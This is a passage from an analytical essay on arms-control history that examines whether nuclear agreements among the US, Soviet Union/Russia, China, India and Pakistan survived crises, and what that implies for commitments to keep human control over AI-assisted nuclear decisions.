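Bidgood also counts George H. W. Bush among the presidents who used the method. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Gorbachev answered within eight days with similar measures. The measures included no inspections. That is encouraging for restraint on AI in nuclear command, where inspections may be impossible, but in 1991 each side could see some of the other's weapons leaving ships and bases. A government that announced a pause in using AI to recommend nuclear responses would have little similar evidence to show.

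### Scientists before the ABM Treaty

Private go-betweens helped with the test ban too. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough* (Pietrobon, 2016) examines the part played by Cousins, an American magazine editor. He met Khrushchev in April 1963 and learned that the Soviet leader believed Washington had first hinted that it would accept three inspections and then demanded more. Cousins could not settle the number of inspections, but he could tell Kennedy that what looked like Soviet obstruction was partly a misunderstanding.

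Scientists had the more ambitious aim of changing what the other side thought was in its interest. In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference of scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The argument did not convince their Soviet colleagues, or Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, repeated it at a summit in 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

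Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), attributes part of this change to a community of American scientists and strategists who developed the theory of arms control and spread it to their Soviet counterparts. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines how this influence worked inside the Soviet Union. Scientists there had few ways to influence policy, but power was so centralised that persuading a few leaders could have a large effect.

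Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Their own defences worked poorly, and they faced an expensive technological race after the US Senate approved an American system in 1969 on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The scientists may have supplied an explanation that leaders adopted once it suited them. Even that would have been useful, because negotiators need a shared idea of what they are limiting, and nuclear powers have no shared idea of human control over AI-assisted decisions.

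The scientists, however, were discussing missile defence itself. Their success is better evidence for holding meetings between experts on warning systems and AI than for expecting cooperation on climate to produce the same understanding. Exchanges in other fields can still help people to meet. Many of the scientists in such talks already had international reputations from their research, which gave governments a reason to let them travel.

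### What a channel can do without trust

States can use a channel to share facts that both sides want known and that the receiver can check. Suppose that after an alarm, a warning officer puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, and the rival then sends a denial. An innocent state would send one 95 per cent of the time and an attacker 90 per cent of the time, so the chance of an attack falls only to 19 per cent. Suppose instead that the rival identifies a research rocket and gives its launch site and course, and the officer's radar confirms them. If an attacker could produce a matching story only 5 per cent of the time, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 per cent. The second message is more reassuring because an attacker would struggle to fake it, even though the officer is no more trusting in general.

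During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet Premier Kosygin that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft flew. The message helped both governments because neither wanted a misreading to cause a clash.

Such a message must also reach the right person in time. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. AI could leave less time to correct such an error if it passed its assessment up the chain of command faster than officers could make a telephone call.

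Military contacts can make dangerous encounters more predictable without making either side less hostile. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the American and Soviet navies adopted signals for close encounters, and their officers met every year to review complaints. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, but kept political and military lines of communication open. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries opened a new line to avoid accidental clashes because relations had become so dangerous, not because other cooperation had led to it. The case for a US-China channel on AI incidents is likewise that it could help prevent accidental clashes even if the two countries don't cooperate elsewhere.

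A channel cannot show that a rival has kept a secret promise. If an officer called to ask whether a machine had generated a threatening alert, the rival could lie. A government that treats communication as a reward may also refuse calls to show displeasure, so a channel that depends on good relations may close during the crisis it was built for.

### Cooperation in orbit

US-Russian space projects are a good test of whether cooperation on difficult technical work protects restraint in other areas. Crews trust the other country's engineers with their lives, the projects last for decades, and rockets have obvious military uses, so any such effect should have appeared there.

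| Period | In orbit | Nuclear arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–75 | Space agreement signed on 24 May 1972; Apollo and Soyuz docked in July 1975 | ABM Treaty and SALT I signed on 26 May 1972 |
| 1979–82 | No second joint flight; the US let the space agreement lapse in 1982 | SALT II signed in 1979 but never ratified |
| 2014–19 | NASA suspended most contacts with Russia but exempted the space station | US accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which ended in 2019 |
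| 2022–26 | The two agencies agreed in July 2022 to carry each other's crew members | Russia suspended New START in 2023; it expired in 2026 |

Apollo-Soyuz looks more like a result of better relations than a cause of them. Richard Nixon and Alexei Kosygin signed the space agreement at the same Moscow summit that produced the ABM Treaty. Engineers from both countries then solved hard problems together, including designing a docking system that suited both spacecraft. But the joint programme could not preserve other cooperation when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and the Polish government imposed martial law in 1981. Washington ended the space agreement itself in protest over Poland. Some practical work continued, such as a satellite system for locating ships and aircraft in distress, which both countries valued for its own sake.

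Cooperation on the International Space Station has lasted far better. After the annexation of Crimea, NASA still needed Russian Soyuz spacecraft to carry its astronauts because it had retired the space shuttle in 2011. In March 2022, a month into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei returned to Earth in a Soyuz with two Russian colleagues. The Russian section kept the station at the right altitude and the American section supplied much of its power, so neither country could easily run it alone. Cooperation was therefore close to self-enforcing, which explains why it survived without general trust between the governments.

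The station's survival did not save the arms treaties, which is evidence against any claim that close technical cooperation is enough to protect restraint. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that cooperation makes restraint more likely to last, because the station operated throughout these years and nobody can observe what would have happened to the treaties without it. Cooperation on the station did not secure restraint in orbit either. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russian cosmonauts, to shelter in their spacecraft.

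The best evidence that space cooperation brought benefits outside space comes from the beginnings of the International Space Station. In 1993 Russia agreed not to give India the technology for producing a type of rocket engine that Washington feared could help with missiles. In the same year the United States invited Russia to join the station and opened the way for it to launch commercial satellites. American officials also hoped that the work would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries. Space cooperation helped to obtain restraint in this case because it was part of a bargain over a transfer that could be observed, not because engineers had come to trust each other by working together in orbit.

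Congress tried to use the International Space Station as leverage over Russia. A 2000 law barred NASA from making certain payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was acting to prevent the spread of weapons technology to Iran. In 2005, with the shuttle due to retire, Congress made an exception so that NASA could keep buying seats on Soyuz. Dependence on Russia kept the station running but left Washington less able to punish Russia for breaking commitments in other areas.

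## How nuclear agreements have fared when relations broke down

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, collapsed several times, as did relations between India and Pakistan. Afterward, governments sometimes refused to open talks, ratify a treaty or renew one, but they were much slower to abandon limits they were already keeping. If restraint depended on tolerable relations, nuclear agreements should have failed whenever relations collapsed.

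### Arms talks, Vietnam and Czechoslovakia

American air strikes on North Vietnam in 1965 led Moscow to freeze most of its dealings with Washington. According to a State Department summary of its records from Lyndon Johnson's presidency, US embassy officials called the freeze "controlled" because Soviet leaders made exceptions for agreements they strongly wanted. One exception was the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The American ambassador, Foy Kohler, thought Moscow pursued the treaty despite Vietnam because it could not afford an arms race in space.

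Talks on strategic weapons took longer to arrange. In June 1967 Kosygin doubted that they could achieve much while Vietnam and the Middle East were in turmoil. A year later he agreed to them, although the Vietnam war was still going on. On 20 August 1968, the day Warsaw Pact forces invaded Czechoslovakia, he proposed that delegations meet in Geneva on 30 September. After the invasion, the White House postponed the summit announcement it had planned for 21 August.

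American officials worried mainly about how a meeting would look. Charles Bohlen of the State Department warned that people would see a summit as condoning the invasion, and that it would undercut efforts to strengthen NATO. Yet by September Johnson was asking about missile talks again, and Moscow responded positively. In late November Johnson's secretaries of state and defence advised him to go ahead. By then Richard Nixon had won the presidential election, and he let Moscow know that he "seriously objected".

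The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, more than a year late. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) attributes the failure of the 1968 plan for talks to the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. Johnson's efforts to revive the plan suggest that the invasion alone might have delayed the talks by only a few months, and that the change of president accounted for much of the delay.

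### Nixon's argument for linkage

On 4 February 1969, two weeks into his presidency, Nixon wrote to his defence secretary that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously", which is close to the strong form of the thesis. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy* reproduces the letter. Nixon noted that Johnson's administration had tried to insulate agreements from conflicts elsewhere. He accepted this for cultural and scientific exchanges but not for the most important issues, because Moscow might use arms talks as a "safety valve" while refusing to compromise elsewhere.

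Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He argued that political quarrels had caused many of the incidents that raised the danger of war over the previous twenty years, and that it would be hard to name one caused by the balance of arms. Arms control by itself might therefore make political conflict safer to pursue without ending it. On this view, insulating arms agreements from political disputes has a drawback, because a state that knows its agreements are safe has less to lose by invading a neighbour.

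Nixon applied linkage loosely. That month he told congressional leaders that progress on political issues was not "a condition" of progress on arms. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his first meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, quotes an American diplomat who judged that the Soviets were "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage". The SALT arms talks opened without a settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East.

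By 1971, according to the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), Kissinger was linking talks on Western access to Berlin to progress in SALT, and SALT to a freeze on the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles. He wanted trade agreements to come last, because he regarded most of them as favours to Moscow.

### The Moscow summit and the mining of Haiphong

The spring of 1972 tested Nixon's claim. North Vietnam, which relied heavily on Soviet weapons, launched a major offensive on 30 March. American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships during the strikes that followed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States would mine the port of Haiphong and resume bombing in the area. He was due in Moscow two weeks later to sign agreements on strategic arms.

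Nixon put the war first, writing in a memo to Kissinger that "we cannot let the Soviet Summit be the primary consideration". Kissinger expected Moscow to cancel the summit and proposed that Washington cancel first to avoid humiliation. The treasury secretary, John Connally, dissuaded them both by pointing out that whichever side cancelled would be blamed. On 11 May the Soviet trade minister indicated to Nixon that the visit was still on.

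When Nixon arrived, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told him that going ahead with the summit had not been easy. Soviet officials repeated this complaint all week, but the State Department's historians found that it did not seem to interfere with the talks. The two governments signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I, along with agreements on health, the environment, science, space and incidents at sea.

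Moscow had several reasons for going ahead. Nixon had visited China in February, and Soviet leaders did not want to be left out of that realignment. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who helped to prepare the summit and later defected, recalled that military leaders hoped arms limits would give them a "breathing space" to catch up technologically. Brezhnev also valued a joint statement of principles, which he could present as American recognition of Soviet equality. He wanted trade as well, and in January he had asked for "positive decisions" on it at the summit.

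The summit is therefore evidence against Nixon's claim that confrontation and cooperation cannot coexist for long. It also gives some support to the weak form of the thesis, because Moscow would have lost the prospect of trade and recognition, as well as the arms limits, if it had cancelled. But it is a less severe test than the later cases, because the two governments were quarrelling over a third country while their direct relations improved.

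### A trade agreement fails and arms talks continue

Senator Henry Jackson and his allies in Congress tied trade to human rights by refusing to grant the Soviet Union normal tariffs unless it let more Jews emigrate. Kissinger reached an informal compromise with Jackson in October 1974, but Moscow rejected it in January 1975. The State Department concludes in its preface to the documents that the episode made détente, the relaxation of tensions with Moscow, an important issue in American domestic politics.

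Brezhnev's stated objection was to interference in Soviet internal affairs, but money mattered too. Congress had capped new export credits at $300 million over four years, while the Soviets had hoped for about $8 billion to develop Siberian oil and gas, according to JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975). Kissinger told reporters that Moscow had probably weighed what it could gain from trade against the intrusion and decided the gains were not worth it.

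Moscow kept its anger over trade separate from arms control. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* relayed to President Gerald Ford an FBI report of a private conversation in which Dobrynin complained bitterly about trade but spoke warmly of the Vladivostok summit. At that summit, in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a new arms treaty. The joint statement in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* called for delegations to resume work on the treaty in Geneva in January 1975.

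Progress on the treaty slowed during 1975 because of a military dispute over whether the agreed totals should include the Soviet Backfire bomber and American cruise missiles. Moscow lost little existing trade, so the episode shows only that disappointed hopes of trade did not end the arms talks.

### SALT II after Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It was in difficulty even before relations broke down. According to the State Department, nineteen senators had signed a letter setting out serious concerns. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay ratification. The White House (1980) said he still considered ratification in the national interest, but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time". In *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, Carter also put off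 new consulates and most of the cultural and economic exchanges then under consideration.

The Senate never approved SALT II, yet both countries largely kept to its limits. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter promised in 1980 to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Ronald Reagan took the same position in 1982. He later wrote that he had done so despite the treaty's flaws, to encourage serious negotiations on reductions (Reagan Library, 1986).

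Complying with SALT II required modest sacrifices from the United States. As it fitted more B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, it dismantled ageing Poseidon submarines to stay within the treaty's limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. In November 1986 it deployed the 131st such bomber without retiring anything, exceeding the combined ceiling of 1,320 on these bombers and multiple-warhead missiles.

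The White House gave three reasons, which Poindexter set out for Reagan in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*: the Senate had never ratified SALT II, the treaty would have expired by then anyway, and the Soviet Union had violated it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the alleged violations: a second new type of land-based missile, too many launchers, and the encryption of data from missile tests. Even so, Reagan (1986) promised Congress that the United States would not deploy more strategic launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly.

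The timing fits poorly with the strong form of the claim. The limits lasted through the war in Afghanistan, martial law in Poland and the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, but Washington exceeded them a month after Reagan and Gorbachev discussed sweeping nuclear cuts at Reykjavik. Cooperation elsewhere cannot explain why the limits lasted either, since Washington was cutting that cooperation back and let the space agreement lapse in 1982. A better explanation is that each country could count the other's launchers by satellite and knew that if it cheated, the other could build more too.

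### Rival navies

The Incidents at Sea Agreement outlasted both détente and the Soviet Union. The United States proposed talks in 1968 after collisions and unsafe flights near ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and naval officers drafted almost all of the text. In remarks published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, a speaker at an event honouring the Russian navy's 300th anniversary said both navies wanted an agreement because they recognised that an accident between heavily armed ships could lead to a world war.

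An agreement like INCSEA becomes more useful as relations get worse. In June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea and amid close encounters in the Mediterranean, US and Russian officers met in Naples and reaffirmed the agreement. The head of the US Navy told Stars and Stripes (2016) that the Americans had used the meeting to complain about the Russian manoeuvres. The two navies met again in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Both meetings came before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they do not show how the agreement fared after it.

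The Incidents at Sea agreement has not ended dangerous behaviour. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea* credits it with easing tensions but cites a count of more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The historian Yuan Zhang, in a talk summary from the Wilson Center, argues that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation. On either account, the navies kept holding meetings even when relations were poor.

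### New START from Crimea to its expiry

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each country inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea, but the inspections and data exchanges continued. In February 2018 both countries announced that they had met the limits on time. American officials valued the treaty because it gave them information about Russia's arsenal, which mattered more as trust fell. In February 2021, with relations still poor, the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed.

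The full-scale war in Ukraine disrupted New START, which Russia's annexation of Crimea had not done. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, complaining that Washington wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and still expected access to its nuclear sites. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) also complains about how the two countries had implemented parts of the treaty.

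Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges but promised to stay within the numerical limits. It had come to see foreign inspectors as a danger, because Ukraine had attacked a Russian bomber base and the United States was arming Ukraine. Keeping to the limits was much less of a burden. But without inspections, the United States became less sure that Russia was observing them.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not respond before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) treats the lack of a response as a refusal. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. By December no negotiations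 had begun, although in November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

Washington and Moscow explain New START's expiry differently. The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a new agreement that included China, which refuses to negotiate because it has only a fraction of the warheads that Russia and the United States have. In the state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), a Russian envoy blamed the United States for wanting to keep its nuclear options open. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions funding cuts at the US agencies that would carry out a successor treaty. Hostility over Ukraine made a new treaty harder to reach, but Washington's concern about China would have been an obstacle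 even without the war.

### Nuclear lists and river water in South Asia

India and Pakistan agreed on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites it covers every 1 January since 1992, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days, and India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (Rediff, 2026) describes relations afterwards as in "deep freeze". Their diplomats still exchanged the lists on 1 January 2026, simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad. This was the 35th exchange in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On Air, 2026).

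The exchange is easy to keep up. Each government decides which sites belong on its list, no inspector checks the lists, and neither government has to go first. Refusing would bring no military benefit and might suggest that a government was planning to attack the sites. The exchange shows that two governments can maintain a nuclear agreement with almost no other cooperation to support it, though it does not prove that the underlying promise would hold in a long war.

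By contrast, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which since 1960 had divided the rivers that flow through India and Pakistan and had survived three wars. It did so after gunmen killed 26 people in April 2025 at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and said the suspension would last until Pakistan credibly gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan does not accept that India may suspend the treaty unilaterally.

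India and Pakistan thus kept one agreement and suspended another during the same crisis. Leverage can explain the difference, but the state of their relations cannot, because it was equally bad for both agreements. India lies upstream, so suspending the water agreement threatens Pakistani farms and does India little harm, whereas neither country could put pressure on the other by withholding a list that protects its own reactors.

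### Comparing the cases

The table compares ten episodes. The entries for military usefulness and public visibility are judgements, and other analysts might rate some of them differently.

| Episode | Formality | Need for inspectors | Military usefulness to both sides | Public visibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1965–67 | Treaty under negotiation | None | High | High | Signed |
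| First SALT talks, 1968 | Planned talks | None | High | High | Over a year late |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | Texts close to signature | None; satellites | High | High | Signed on schedule |
| SALT II talks, 1975 | Continuing talks | None; satellites | High | Medium | Continued |
| SALT II, 1980–86 | Signed but unratified | None; satellites | Medium | High for the Senate vote, low for daily compliance | Never ratified; largely observed |
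| Incidents at Sea, 2014–21 | Agreement in force | None; ships and aircraft see each other | High | Low | Continued |
| New START, 2014–21 | Treaty in force | Yes | High | Medium | Observed, then extended |
| New START, 2022–26 | Treaty in force | Yes | Medium | High | Inspections ended; expired without a successor |
| Nuclear facility lists, 2025–26 | Treaty in force | None | Medium | Low | Exchanged on time |
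| Indus Waters Treaty, 2025 | Treaty in force | Some site visits | None; leverage for India | High | India suspended it |

Whether an agreement was legally binding explains little about whether states kept to it. Washington and Moscow observed SALT II for years although it never became binding, while Russia and India suspended treaties that were in force. The need for ratification may even have hurt SALT II, because it required a public vote at a particularly bad time.

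Whether an agreement needs inspectors matters more. Agreements that relied on satellites, or on what sailors could see for themselves, had no inspectors for a hostile government to turn away. New START relied on inspectors, and its inspections ended while its limits remained. But Russia continued to admit American inspectors for six years after it annexed Crimea, so needing inspectors makes an agreement more fragile without making its failure certain.

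The public visibility of a new step better predicts whether governments will take it. Johnson postponed a summit and Carter delayed a Senate vote because going ahead would have looked like accepting an invasion. Few voters noticed when a submarine was scrapped or naval officers met in Naples. The main exception is the 1972 summit, where both leaders wanted the prestige that publicity would bring.

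Military usefulness to both sides best distinguishes the limits that lasted from the agreements that did not. It explains the survival of the naval agreement, the long unofficial observance of SALT II and New START's survival after 2014. It also fits the contrast between the nuclear lists and the Indus treaty. It does not explain why SALT started late or why the Senate never voted on SALT II, since both governments saw value in each. Those were the cases where a leader would have had to make a public gesture towards an invader.

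This reasoning can become circular, because it is easy to call any agreement useful once it has survived. Evidence from before the shock helps avoid this. Brezhnev pressed for arms and trade agreements months before the mining of Haiphong, and the American navy asked for talks after collisions. The evidence on New START after 2022 is weaker, because we infer that the limits still suited Russia largely from its decision to keep them.

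By these standards, the promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions looks durable, since it needs neither inspectors nor a summit. Limits on AI decision support are at a disadvantage because governments would still have to negotiate them and find a way to check compliance.

### Failing to agree and failing to comply

Much of the appeal of the strong form of the thesis comes from failures to reach agreement, such as the delay to SALT, the unratified SALT II and the lack of a successor to New START. No state broke a binding commitment in any of these cases. Governments also sometimes reached new agreements when relations were poor, as with the Outer Space Treaty and the extension of New START.

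Five of the episodes test whether governments kept a nuclear promise when relations broke down: SALT II, Incidents at Sea, the two periods of New START, and the nuclear lists. The only clear case of non-compliance for which a government gave bad relations as a main reason is Russia's refusal of New START inspections in 2022 and its suspension of the treaty the next year. As far as outsiders could tell, governments kept the core of each promise through the initial shock, including New START's numerical limits. The United States later exceeded SALT II's limits, but relations had improved by then and it gave reasons other than bad relations. These cases are enough to reject the claim that restraint always fails when relations break down.

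This record is too small to show how often restraint lasts. If agreements survived each shock only 55 per cent of the time, five survivals in a row would still occur about once in twenty tries (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Even that calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes independent cases and New START appears twice. The episodes also come from only two pairs of rivals, and they are well known because something dramatic either happened or failed to happen. A random selection of obscure agreements might have survived less often.

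States also tend to sign only agreements they expect to keep. Most of the promises in the table required them to give up little that they badly wanted, so the record may overstate the prospects for limits on AI tools that a military considers essential.

The table includes no secret breaches. In April 1972, a month before the Moscow summit, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme during the best years of détente, which Moscow admitted only in 1992. Anyone compiling a similar table in 1975 would have counted the convention as a success. Most of the promises in the table concerned things the other side could see, such as missile silos, warships or a list delivered on New Year's Day. A promise about software in a warning centre is closer to the one on biological weapons, where good relations did not secure compliance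 and outsiders took many years to establish the truth.

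## The United States and China, 2021 to 2026

The United States and China are the only rivals to have made a joint promise about AI and nuclear weapons. The nuclear agreements that survived breakdowns between Washington and Moscow, or between India and Pakistan, did not concern AI. US-Chinese relations worsened and recovered more than once between 2021 and 2026, so this case is the most direct test of whether cooperation in other domains helps sustain such a promise.

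### Climate cooperation as an oasis

John Kerry, the US climate envoy, went to Tianjin in September 2021 for climate talks. He wanted to keep climate separate from the rest of US-China relations, an idea that Asia Society reports a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had dismissed early on. Wang Yi, then China's foreign minister, spoke to Kerry by video link. According to the official Chinese account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), Wang called cooperation "the only right choice" for the two countries. But he also compared their work on climate to an oasis that the surrounding desert could soon swallow. Rappler quoted him as saying that climate cooperation "cannot be separated" from wider relations. Kerry replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", as Stanway (2021) reported the next day in *U.S.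 climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*.

In Wang's image of an oasis in a desert, bad relations can destroy cooperation on climate, but he did not suggest that climate cooperation would protect promises on other issues. He may have been predicting that hostility would wear down officials' willingness to work together, or warning that Beijing itself would end the work to put pressure on Washington, as it did less than a year later.

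### The channels China closed in 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China claims the island and treats such visits as support for Taiwanese independence. On 5 August China responded with eight measures, listed in its foreign ministry's statement *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate.

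Beijing left trade off the list of cooperation it withdrew to punish Washington, although trade was worth far more to both countries than anything on the list. China lost little by refusing to meet American officers, but cutting trade would have hurt its own exporters. This fits the earlier doubt about whether a state would carry out a threat to give up valuable trade.

The maritime meetings are the most worrying loss for anyone who hopes to rely on a channel in a crisis. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting under their agreement on incidents at sea through some of the worst years of the Cold War. China cancelled the maritime meetings, the nearest equivalent, within days of a political quarrel. The Soviet and Chinese governments seem to have valued such contact differently. A navy that wants foreign ships to stay away from its coast may see some advantage in leaving their captains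 unsure how it will react.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping still met in Bali in November 2022, where Xi set out four "red lines" for Washington. The first was Taiwan, and the others were democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. But the military channels stayed closed for more than a year after Pelosi's visit.

### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi began to repair relations at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that Biden stressed that the two countries were in competition. Over the following year they nonetheless reopened all three military channels that China had cancelled. They also resumed work against the drug trade, and China placed controls on 55 synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them. Officials held talks on AI, and each government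 co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. Beijing counted more than 20 channels of communication that the two sides had restarted or set up over Biden's term.

Nuclear arms control did not advance alongside cooperation in other areas. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to holding any nuclear arms talks. If cooperation on drugs, climate and military contacts generally made restraint on weapons easier to discuss, the effect should have been visible in a year when all three were growing.

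The exception came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never made this statement before. The American readout adds that they stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) also reported.

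These readouts agree, which matters because readouts of the same meeting often differ. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains the sentence on nuclear weapons almost word for word, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed", but leaves out the sentence on military AI. The ministry's fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published the same day, includes both sentences and lists them among the meeting's "common understandings". Officials must have settled the wording together, and no later American-Chinese exchange on the subject has matched it.

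The promise appeared in a passage about AI that did not mention arms control. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that efforts to reduce nuclear risks could "piggyback" on the momentum for managing new technologies, and the Lima promise looks like an early example. Beijing could accept one sentence on nuclear weapons in that passage without appearing to negotiate over its arsenal, which is growing but still much smaller than the American one.

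Neither government attached a condition to the sentence, but the same Chinese readout repeats the four red lines, warns that nobody must challenge them, and calls them "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. American officials usually use "guardrails" to mean military channels and crisis procedures, whereas Xi meant that Washington should leave Taiwan alone. So Beijing did not tie human control directly to Taiwan, but it said the whole relationship depended on Taiwan, and in 2022 it had shown which parts of that relationship it was prepared to cut.

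### The tariff conflict of 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by April the two countries had raised tariffs on each other to more than 100 per cent. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Negotiators agreed in Geneva in May to lower tariffs and issued a joint statement. *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (White House, 2025) called it the first joint statement on trade with China in many years.

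Trump and Xi reached a wider deal in South Korea that autumn. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to halt the flow to the United States of chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, remove most of its controls on rare earths, and end retaliation against American chip companies. The deal tied trade to cooperation on drug enforcement, which China had suspended over Taiwan in 2022.

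The two governments do not appear to have repeated the Lima statement jointly during 2025, but neither appears to have withdrawn it, and each restated its principle separately. The United States did so with Britain and France at the United Nations, and China did so in its white paper of November 2025, which called for human control of all relevant weapons systems. The white paper came out after the trade deal, so it does not show what Beijing would have been willing to say at the height of the conflict in April.

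The promise outlasted a severe trade war, at least formally, which counts against the strong form of the thesis. But the trade war was a weak test, because tariffs gave neither military a new reason to let a machine make launch decisions, and Beijing could not have gained leverage by renouncing the statement. A hint that software might launch Chinese missiles would have alarmed many countries besides the United States. Rare earths were much better leverage, because American factories would soon run short of them. India made a similar choice in the same year when it suspended its water treaty with Pakistan but continued to exchange lists of nuclear sites.

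### Washington in September 2026

Relations improved quickly in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by this phrase. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, and Beijing as a doctrine for the relationship.

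Taiwan was central to the Chinese account of the summit. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang says the issue "affects the entire relationship" and warns of clashes and even conflicts if Washington handles it badly. This repeats the oasis argument, with Taiwan named as the source of the desert. Wang also says the presidents agreed on more contact between their militaries. He does not mention AI, although Trump later said that he and Xi had discussed it.

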